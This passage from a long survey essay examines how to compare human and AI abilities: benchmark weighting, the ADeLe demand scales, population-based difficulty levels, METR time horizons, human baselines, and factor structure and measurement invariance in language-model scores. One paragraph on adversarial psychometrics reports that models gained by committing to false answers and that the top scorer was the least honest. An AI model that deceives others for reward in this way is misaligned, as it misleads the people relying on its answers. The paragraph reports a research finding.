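On GLUE, whose tasks are more alike, the first search reversed only 11% of pairs. Across the benchmarks that use averages, rankings changed more easily when the tasks disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.96. A benchmark designer could make a ranking perfectly stable by copying one task many times, but the benchmark would then measure only one thing. We should also expect a comparison between people and AI to be sensitive to the weights, because the two groups find different tasks hard. A wide enough lead on most tasks would still hold under any moderate change in the weights.

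Arrow's theorem covers every possible pattern of votes, but real tests often produce patterns that can be ranked consistently. When Gordienko and colleagues compared models on three measures of accuracy, majority voting always gave a consistent ranking. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it did so 81% of the time. Where there is no consistent ranking, they recommend checking whether one model beats all the others and, if none does, reporting a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from another collection, this method gave a full ranking for 40, only a winner for 21, and a shortlist for 18. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out, however, that benchmark designers usually aim for a complete ranking.

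### What counts as one skill

Felten could say that professionals beat him at every skill because the skills he chose were fairly broad. If we split throwing into right-handed and left-handed throwing, an ordinary left-handed person may well beat a right-handed professional at left-handed throwing. Splitting a skill can remove dominance but can't create it, because a mind that leads on every part also leads on their average. If we split skills finely enough, no AI will dominate anyone, since almost everyone knows something about their own life that no AI has a record of.

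Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial problems in which each of 1,024 options had a score on several criteria. The share of options that no other option dominated was under 5% with two criteria, about 50% with seven, and over 99% with 20.

Composite scores and votes also depend on how we divide the skills. In the four-skill example, each side wins two votes. If we split mathematics into algebra and geometry and the AI leads on both, it wins by three votes to two. If we instead split object tracking into tracking by sight and tracking by sound, the person could win. The composite score in *A Definition of AGI* weights ten broad abilities equally, so splitting one of them in two would raise its share from one tenth to two elevenths.

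A reader of Felten's post objected that we know which skills a center fielder needs but may not know which skills make up intelligence. Intelligence has no equivalent of baseball's rules, which determine what helps a team win, so researchers need another reason to group tasks into one skill. They could group tasks on which performance rises and falls together, as psychologists do, but the groups that fit people may not fit AI. Prunty and colleagues chose their 18 capabilities from research on human cognition, taking into account what matters at work. Such a list is reasonable for deciding who should do a job, but a researcher interested in scientific discovery might divide the skills differently.

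Goldfeder and colleagues think any fixed list of skills is a mistake, because the number of possible skills is unlimited. They would instead measure how quickly an AI learns new tasks, which would reward it for skills that nobody thought to test. But an AI might learn languages faster than people and learn to handle unfamiliar objects more slowly, so someone would still have to decide which new tasks to include and how much each one matters. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks outside human abilities only if they are useful, but they leave it to others to define usefulness.

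## The view that human performance can calibrate a common scale for each ability

Comparing people and AI skill by skill still requires a unit for each skill. If an AI correctly answers 80% of algebra questions and 60% of planning questions, it may be better at planning, because the planning questions may have been much harder. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and his colleagues want to give each ability its own scale and use human performance to set the units. We could then say, for example, that the hardest questions an AI can answer are ones that one person in 1,000 can answer in algebra and one in three can answer in planning.

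The ADeLe Team, a group that includes Hernández-Orallo, starts from the tasks instead of the test-takers. It objects to factor analysis and item response theory because their results depend on which AI models take the tests, and developers replace those models every few months. For example, if all the models of one generation had the same level of an ability, that ability would cause no differences between their scores, so factor analysis could not find it.

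### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a set of rated questions called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote rubrics for 18 dimensions, of which eleven are cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are kinds of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long a competent person needs to answer it. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to "5 or above", with examples. In a classic puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle could be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

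GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

To measure a model's ability on one dimension, Zhou and colleagues use only questions whose level on that dimension is at least as high as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For knowledge of natural science, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would have cut that percentage to below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3, because the curve depends on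 the success rate at each level, not the number of questions.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that the method is less accurate for jagged profiles. Suppose a question needs level 4 knowledge of mathematics and level 3 knowledge of natural science, and a model is at level 6 in mathematics but level 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know the science, but the failure will lower its score for mathematics.

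Even so, the ratings predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's success from the ratings alone. Given one question that the model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the program gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 81% for kinds of task the program had not seen and 75% for new benchmarks. The rubrics therefore capture much of what makes questions hard for language models. But these results come only from language models, so they do not show that a level 4 question is equally demanding for a person.

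### Levels based on the world's population

The rubrics alone do not make level 4 in one ability comparable with level 4 in another, so Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level *l*. At level 3, that is one person in 100. They based the rule on knowledge questions, whose levels run from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

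Romero and colleagues wanted to replace this rule with estimates of how people would actually do. They define a question's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's people who would answer correctly under exam conditions, and B is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a question that everyone can answer has level 0, one that a tenth of people can answer has level 1, and one that a thousandth can answer has level 3.

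Romero and colleagues treat this as a ratio scale. Level 0 has a clear meaning, and changing the base multiplies every level by the same number, just as changing from metres to feet multiplies every length. But using a logarithm is a choice. A question that one person in 10,000 can answer is at level 4, so it looks twice as hard as a level 2 question, which one person in 100 can answer. If we measured difficulty by how many people we would have to ask to find one who knew the answer, the level 4 question would be 100 times as hard. Human performance determines the order of the questions, but how many times harder one is than another depends on a convention.

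### Estimating how everyone would do

Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world, so Romero and colleagues started from five sets of existing results:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science at about ages 10 and 14
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning tests that almost 97,000 people took in its original study
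- a two-minute reasoning test that 168,415 British adults took for the UK Biobank health study
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions that 189 people in the US and UK answered

They then asked language models to estimate how people worldwide would do. One PISA question asks for a man's walking speed, given the length of his pace, and 19% of the students got it right. In the prompt, they described the students, gave the question and the 19% figure, and asked what percentage of people worldwide would succeed, taking into account age, schooling, health and forgetting. An answer of 8% would raise the question's level from 0.7 to 1.1.

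To test this method, they gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or one country's students, and asked for the rate in the full sample, which was already known. The table shows the models' average errors, along with the error from assuming that the full sample did as well as the subgroup.

| Test | Error of the language models, in percentage points | Error without a language model |
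|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 3.0 to 4.3 | 6.8 |
| PISA | 8.7 to 11.2 | Not given |
| TIMSS | 12.1 to 16.4 | 12.9 |

The language models clearly helped on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five models did worse than the simple assumption, and the best improved on it by less than one point. The quality of the TIMSS predictions also varied by country, which is a serious weakness for a method meant to represent the whole world. Their correlation with the true rates was about 0.59 in a group of countries that included the United States and England, but only 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt.

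Extrapolating to the world population is also harder than the task in this test, where the subgroup was always part of the full sample. On ICAR, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world population differed from the sample's actual success rates by an average of 17 percentage points, and Grok 3's by 34. Without a worldwide sample, we cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* calls the extrapolation too fragile for now and instead uses real students' results on 183 TIMSS questions. It constructs an imaginary student, roughly comparable to one in the top fifth, who correctly answers every question that at least 20% of 13- and 14-year-olds got right and fails the rest. Language models overtook this student between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that allowed a comparison. The method assumes that all students find the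 same questions hard, but a real student in the top fifth would miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right.

### Knowledge compared with other abilities

Romero and colleagues also used their estimates to check the spacing of the rubrics' levels. For each dimension, they calculated the base from how quickly the estimated share of people who succeed falls as the level rises. A base of 5 means that each extra level divides that share by 5.

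| Dimension | Base | Fall in the share of successful people from level 3 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.2 | 295-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26-fold |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3-fold |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 2.6-fold |

Romero and colleagues conclude that, on comparable scales, current AI systems stand higher in knowledge than in other abilities relative to people. This is partly because knowledge has a high base. An AI that improves from level 3 to level 5 in knowledge can answer questions that far fewer people can answer, whereas the same improvement in quantitative reasoning makes much less difference. But attention has an even higher base, so the conclusion also depends on how high AI systems score on each rubric, and the paper does not list those scores. Some of the bases are also uncertain. The fitted line for understanding other minds wrongly implied that people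 find more demanding questions easier, probably because there were too few hard questions.

Knowledge levels also need careful interpretation because different people know different things. Suppose there are 1,000 professions of equal size, and each has one question that all its members, and nobody else, can answer. Each question is at level 3, because one person in 1,000 can answer it. An AI that answers 500 of the questions does far better than anyone alive, but its ability is only 3, which seems to put it level with one person in 1,000. With reasoning questions, the same one in 1,000 people might be able to answer every question at level 3, and an AI with an ability of 3 would then have millions of human rivals.

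### Where the levels lose their human meaning

About 8.2 billion people are alive. With a base of 10, a question that only one of them could answer has a level of log₁₀(8,200,000,000), or about 9.9. If nobody could answer it, p would be zero and the level would be infinite. The scale therefore couldn't separate two AI systems that solved problems beyond every living person, even if one solved much harder problems than the other. Changing the base only moves this limit to a different level. With the base of 5.1 for knowledge, a question that only one person could answer is at level 14. Researchers could still write rubrics for higher levels, but those levels would no longer measure how many people succeed.

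Test data can directly establish only much lower levels. If 100,000 randomly chosen people try a question and all fail, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 people could answer it, which puts its level above 4.5. The limit is even lower for multiple-choice questions, which make up all of the ICAR and UK Biobank tests. About a quarter of people will guess correctly on a question with four options, so its level can hardly be above 0.6 unless the wrong options are misleading. We therefore have to estimate high levels by extrapolating from much easier questions.

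The same problem arises with the strongest AI models. No question in the first version of ADeLe has a rating above level 5, so a model with an ability of 6 gets that score from easier questions, most of which it can answer. The scale can show that such a model is very good, but it measures the model's ability much less precisely than it would a weaker model's.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

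METR's time horizon has no such limit in principle, because a task can take any length of time. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives horizons for 80% reliability, and bases both on more than a hundred software tasks.

METR first records how long people take to complete each task. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits the equation

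log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The 50% horizon is the human time at which the two terms on the right are equal. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the human time doubles, its odds are 2 to 1 on one-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on 30-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% horizon at two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025). It found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months, or a little more than tripled each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would be an eightfold increase each year.

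The best models have become hard to measure even on this scale. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier margins of error. By June, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America describes the times for these longer tasks as estimates.

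Timing people on such tasks is difficult. In the original study, people had at most eight hours, while the ECI implies a horizon of about 64 hours for Claude Fable 5.2. Researchers also can't measure a human time for a task that no person has completed.

A long horizon on software tasks is also weak evidence of good judgement. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

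METR's equation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a curve that could bend to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people 2 minutes were about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

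Fithian's curve can correct the spacing. METR's method assumes only that tasks which take people longer tend to be harder for AI, not that a task is equally hard for both. This assumption is weaker than scalar invariance, but it doesn't let us say whether a model does the tasks better than people.

METR's way of calculating human time makes that comparison even harder, because it averages only the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time. Suppose ten experts attempt a task, four finish it in about four hours, and six fail. METR would count it as a four-hour task. A model that completed it half the time would have done better than the experts, who succeeded 40% of the time, but it would appear to be only half as reliable as an expert.

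### The quality of human baselines

Poor data on people can undermine any of these scales. In a 2025 review of human baselines in AI evaluations, Wei and colleagues found that researchers often tested few people, or whoever was easy to recruit. Researchers also did not always give people and models the same questions, and they often failed to report how uncertain the human scores were.

These faults can change the result of a comparison. Suppose ten people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of the group they represent runs from about 59% to 81%, so an AI that scores 78% may or may not be above that average. Testing 400 people would narrow the interval to about 68.5% to 71.5%. A larger sample would not help if the people had answered easier questions than the AI, or if they were all university students and the claim was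 about adults in general.

The choice of people matters more for some abilities than for others. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the world's population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which could make human level easier for AI to reach, but the effect is small on their logarithmic scale. If a third of the world could not answer any question, leaving them out would lower every level by about 0.18. Testing only specialists would have a much larger effect. If half the specialists in a field can answer a question, and only one person in 1,000 is a specialist, the question's level is 0.3 among specialists but 3.3 for the world.

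Human samples are small partly because AI benchmarks are too long for people to complete. At one minute per question, the law questions in MMLU alone would take more than 29 hours. A 2025 article in the journal *Intelligence* proposed benchmarks of about 60 questions, including versions with human norms, which are scores from a large sample of people that show where a new test-taker would rank. Sixty questions would take about an hour, so researchers could test hundreds of people under the same conditions as the AI.

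Short tests are less precise. If a test-taker has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error of their score is 6.5 percentage points on 60 questions, compared with 1.2 on 1,763. Researchers can recover some of the lost precision by keeping the questions that best separate strong test-takers from weak ones. But almost all people may correctly answer a question that separates AI models well, so researchers would need to choose questions that work for both groups. Norms would then show how an AI's score ranks among people's scores. To conclude that its ability has the same rank, researchers would still have to assume that the questions are equally hard for people and AI of equal ability.

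### Questions that AI systems set each other

Human norms are little help once AI systems can correctly answer every question that people can write. Adversarial psychometrics, a method proposed in 2026, avoids this limit by having AI systems write questions for each other.

In each round, one system writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Each of the others estimates the probability that the committed answer is "yes" and loses points equal to the square of its error. If the committed answer is "yes", a system that said 90% loses 0.01, one that said 50% loses 0.25, and one that said 10% loses 0.81. The system that wrote the question earns more when the others' estimates are more spread out, so it has a reason to write questions that some of them can answer and others can't. It would gain little by asking whether it is thinking of an even number, because sensible opponents would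 all say 50%.

No judge has to know the right answer, which is the main advantage when the questions are too hard for people to check. In a first trial with 11 language models, the ranking correlated at 0.94 with the models' average results on ordinary benchmarks. But the rules reward deception. When a model committed to a false answer, it scored 2.4 times as much for its question as when it committed to a true one, and the model with the best overall score was the least honest. The scores therefore partly measure how well a model misleads others and predicts when they will mislead it.

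People do not take part in this method, so it makes no assumption about which questions they find hard, but its ranking also cannot show whether AI exceeds them. One variant uses ratings like those in chess, which could include people as players. Suppose a person loses to system A in three contests out of four, A loses to B equally often, and B to C. The ratings would then put C's odds of beating the person at 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1. A scale could therefore start with people and continue far beyond the best of them.

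The calculation works only if the same ability decides every contest. If A beats the person by knowing more facts and B beats A by reasoning better, multiplying the odds may give the wrong answer. Researchers could check the predicted odds of 27 to 1 by having C play the person a few hundred times. After ten steps at 3 to 1, the predicted odds would be 59,049 to 1, which no realistic number of contests with people could confirm.

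## Whether AI and human test scores have the same structure

The dispute between the four positions depends partly on two empirical questions. The first is whether test scores correlate among AI systems as they do among people, which bears on configural and metric invariance. The second is whether the same test items are hard for people and AI systems, which bears on scalar invariance. There is a fair amount of evidence on both questions, but most of it comes from AI systems alone or from AI systems imitating people.

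### How much one factor explains

In people, scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. The general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores according to Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, and 40% to 60% according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

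These percentages depend on the method. Factor analysis counts only the variation that tests share. Principal component analysis, which Krakauer uses, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, including some that is specific to single tests. If five tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, a general factor accounts for 50% of the variation, but the first principal component accounts for 60%. With twelve such tests, the component's share falls to 54%. Principal component analysis therefore tends to give a higher figure when a study uses few benchmarks.

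Burnell and co-authors (2023) explained the scores of 29 language models with three factors in an early analysis. Kearns (2025) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the fit was poor. A sample of 29 is also small for this purpose, since an estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.14.

Ilić and Gignac studied many more models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. They chose 12 tests and sorted them into four abilities from the CHC model of human intelligence: reasoning about new problems, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.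 These results are now dated, because all the models are from before 2025 and half of them had fewer than about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

The general factor was strong, but the four human abilities did not appear beneath it. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with all four, it gave impossible negative variances for two of them. The model fit acceptably only after they replaced the four with one combined factor for knowledge and reading, and let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained.

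The correlations departed from the human pattern on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a short scene. Ilić and Gignac had classed it as a reasoning test, along with two sets of arithmetic problems. It correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the arithmetic sets, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test.

This looks like a failure of configural invariance, but HellaSwag may instead have been mislabeled. Ilić and Gignac sorted the tests by content and did not give them to people. People's HellaSwag scores might also group with their reading scores, in which case the structure might be the same. Deciding between these explanations would require human scores on the same 12 tests.

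More recent scores show an even stronger factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer asked how the general factor had changed as developers built models in new ways. Of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, 19 had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variation among them. Krakauer then split a set of four benchmarks into periods:

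| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period began when developers started releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer interprets the fall as a sign that models were becoming more specialised.

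The 64% is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average by chance. Krakauer also used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more than a factor from randomly shuffled scores would. The analysis kept only the first factor each time it was run, but it could not be run on the last four models.

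A better comparison is between the two middle periods, which each have five benchmarks and seven models. The share fell from 92% to 77%, which fits Krakauer's account, but seven models per period are still too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against each other once the general factor is removed. After each model's general score was subtracted, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. Most of this pattern comes from the subtraction itself. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the general score, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

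How the benchmarks grouped is more informative. Competition mathematics grouped with PhD-level science (residual correlation 0.59), and school arithmetic grouped with coding (0.53).

### How the choice of scale changes the number of factors

Kearns had the largest sample, with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of problems on which early language models did worse than people. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor.

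Kearns then rescaled the scores with the S-shaped curve from item response theory, so that a rise from 90% to 95% counted for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The dominant factor split into three, which explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation. The first loaded most on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of a situation over many steps.

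Kearns thinks the single factor was a stand-in for model size. But the split was almost the same whether or not the analysis included size, so the rescaling seems to have caused the split. Kearns also allowed the three factors to correlate, so a general factor could still sit above them, as one does above the broad abilities in the CHC model. The result shows that the number of factors in AI scores can depend on how researchers space those scores.

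The four studies give these figures:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation only |

All four analyses treat a whole benchmark or task as one item. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that this is usual because a psychometric model has to estimate at least one number for every question, and there are far fewer AI models than questions. MMLU alone has 15,908 questions. Analyses of whole benchmarks can't show whether the questions inside them work the same way for AI as for people.

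### Why a strong factor may not be the human one

If a psychologist tested children aged 4 to 16 as one group, the older children would do better at vocabulary, arithmetic and drawing. Scores on the three tests would therefore correlate strongly, even if they correlated only weakly among children of the same age.

Release dates have a similar effect on AI models, because later models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer found that a steady trend over time accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores on each of the five benchmarks. If the trend accounted for 60% of the variation on each of two otherwise unrelated benchmarks, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.6, which is higher than the average correlation between mental tests in people.

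The trend explains only part of the factor. When Krakauer removed it, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Model size also matters. When Kearns took it into account, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The lower figure is close to the human average, although the tasks differed from those in human tests.

Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. A developer with a large budget can buy more practice material for mathematics, coding and science, which will raise all three scores. The scores will then correlate across developers, even if the models solve the three kinds of problem in unrelated ways. Schools have a similar effect on people, but they don't design their lessons around the subtests of an intelligence test.

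These influences make it hard to say what population a sample of AI models represents. In a good study of people, each person is a roughly independent draw from a population that changes slowly. But AI models are often variants of one another, and their population changes whenever developers adopt a new method.

Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-copies did not distort the size of the factor in their data. But near-copies do make the results look more precise than they are. If 500 models are all close variants of ten originals, we learn little more from them than we would from the ten.

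AI systems may not even belong in one group. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used AI models as stand-ins for real people on a 44-item personality test. In each of the five pairs of models listed, 17 to 22 items had significantly different loadings between the two models, even though both had received the same demographic details. Loadings may differ less on ability tests, but anyone who pools AI models from different developers should check whether they do.

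None of this shows that the AI factor differs from the human one. Measurement invariance does not depend on why test-takers differ in a trait, so the loadings could be the same even if AI models differ because of spending on computers and people differ because of genes and schooling. The loadings could also be quite different even if a factor explained 66% of the variation in both groups. To find out whether they match, researchers need to compare the loadings of the same tests in both groups.

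The closest thing to such a comparison uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing part of a pattern. Psychologists use them as a standard measure of reasoning about new problems. Among the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on a picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with average scores on ordinary benchmarks. If that held more widely, the test would have a much lower loading in AI than we would expect from its role in human testing. But they tested at most ten models, so the standard error is at least 0.3 and the true correlation could easily be 0.5.

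### Whether the same questions are hard

Comparing the average AI with the average person also requires scalar invariance, so researchers need to know how hard each question is for each group. They usually report a rank correlation and a root mean square error. The rank correlation measures how similarly the questions rank by difficulty in the two groups, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The root mean square error measures how far apart the two sets of difficulties typically are, in logits. An error of 2 logits is large, since a difference of that size would turn a 50% chance of success into 88%.

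The oldest results are mainly of historical interest. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) reports a strong correlation between the responses of language models and people on items that tested reasoning about sentences. But the models did no better than a random baseline at predicting item-total correlations, which measure how closely success on one item tracks success on the whole test. An item-total correlation is roughly comparable to a loading, so these results suggest that the same items can be hard for two groups without measuring the same thing in both.

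Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, compared six models with US college students on 20 algebra questions. They collected 150 sets of answers from each model and at least 99 student answers to each question. Four of the models, all from before 2025, gave these results:

| Test-taker | Rank correlation with the students | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|
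| GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| Llama 3 | 0.32 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −0.07 | 1.37 |
| 50 of the students | 0.89 | 0.55 |

GPT-3.5 matched the students' order of difficulty almost as well as a group of 50 students did, but its error was more than three times as large. Llama 2 had the smallest error of any model, even though its order of difficulty was unrelated to the students'. A model can therefore match the students well on one measure and poorly on the other.

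Liu and colleagues also placed the models on the students' ability scale by fixing every question's difficulty at its value for students. GPT-4's average ability came out at 0.00, the same as the students'. Because this method uses all 20 questions as anchors, it assumes scalar invariance and can't be used to test it. The difficulties estimated from GPT-4's own answers were typically 2.27 logits away from the students', so the equal averages don't show that GPT-4 was as good at algebra as a typical student.

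### Separating a general advantage from uneven difficulty

An error in logits combines a common shift, which looks the same as a difference in ability, with an uneven part that varies from one question to the next. Only the uneven part shows a failure of scalar invariance. The two are related by

total error² = common shift² + uneven part²

so we can work out the uneven part whenever a study reports the total error and the common shift.

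Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report both in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. They used 536 middle-school students' answers to 15 questions on subtracting fractions, and ran each of eight AI set-ups 536 times on the same questions. In the simplest condition, they asked the AI to predict a typical student's answers. The last column of the table follows from the formula. A negative shift means the questions looked easier for the AI.

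| AI set-up | Rank correlation | Total error | Common shift | Uneven part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning on | 0.66 | 3.96 | −2.98 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning on | 0.24 | 6.31 | −5.96 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, reasoning off | 0.00 | 6.57 | −4.01 | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 0.08 | 5.95 | −5.72 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 0.37 | 3.80 | −2.29 | 3.0 |
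| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.50 | 4.20 | −0.78 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.54 | 4.50 | 0.83 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.40 | 4.46 | 2.71 | 3.5 |

Most of the error for DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning on is a common shift, while almost all of the error for the two Qwen models is uneven. Even the smallest uneven part, 1.6 logits, is large for a test that covers only fraction subtraction.

These figures may be misleading because the difficulty estimates for very easy and very hard questions are unreliable. Each set-up gave nearly the same answers every time, and a question that a model always gets right has no finite difficulty in logits. Success rates avoid this problem and still show an uneven pattern in some models. Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning off had an average success rate 27 percentage points above the students', but on individual questions the gap typically differed from that average by about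 42 points.

The other, more serious reason is that the models were predicting what a typical student would write, so a wrong answer might be an imitation of a student's mistake. Difficulty in this study therefore partly measures how well a model predicts students' answers. When the researchers told Gemini 3.0 Flash which of five fraction skills each imaginary student had mastered, the rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.86 and the error fell from 6.31 to 1.30 logits, although the model's own ability to subtract fractions had not changed.

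In some other studies, models answered school questions without playing a role. Zhou, Liu and colleagues report that strong models scored between the 95th and 99th percentiles of students on a US national test of mathematics and reading. These percentiles describe total scores, and a model can match a high-scoring student's total with a very different pattern of right and wrong answers.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 advanced mathematics questions from the answers of 35 models. They state that these estimates measure how hard a question is for models, not how complex it is for people. Such estimates are useful for comparing models with one another, but not with people.

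### Why agreement on the order is not enough

In the earlier three-item example, the items had the same order of difficulty for the person and the AI, giving a rank correlation of 1, yet the choice of anchor still decided whether the person or the AI came out ahead. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps in difficulty between items, which determines how far ahead the AI is.

A high rank correlation at least rules out the worst case, in which questions that are easy for one group are hard for the other. Even that much agreement may be missing when a test uses pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models both a picture version and a text version of Raven's matrices. People had averaged 81% on the pictures in an earlier study, but nine people who tried the text version averaged about 43% to 44%. The models tended to do better on the text. The order of difficulty was therefore reversed,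 though the format may not be the only reason, since the two versions used different puzzles.

### Studies that include people and AI together

Sühr and colleagues tested personality items for invariance. We know of no study that tests ability items for it with people and AI systems in the same analysis. One may well exist in research on educational testing, where comparisons of students and chatbots are common.

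The study by Haznitrama and colleagues comes fairly close to a direct comparison, because 11 people took two of the same tests as ten AI models. In one, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, and loses marks for returning to a box that cannot contain one. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on the hardest version that used pictures. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score on a picture version from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information.

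The researchers concluded that people mainly have trouble remembering where they have looked, while models have trouble using information in front of them. If so, the same score reflects different abilities in the two groups, which would be a failure of configural invariance. But the models may just have been bad at reading the pictures. The large gain from adding text fits this simpler explanation, and poor vision is the kind of contextual variable that Macphail warned about in animal studies.

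The researchers also calculated how closely each model's pattern of strong and weak results matched the human pattern. The median rank correlation between pairs of people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.79 and GPT-5 reached 0.72, while the other eight models were close to zero or negative. As models become more capable, their strengths and weaknesses might therefore become more like people's. But Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite research on simulated students in which smaller models sometimes matched people better than larger ones did. With 11 people and ten models, the newer study is too small to settle the matter or to estimate loadings.

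### An experiment that would decide the matter

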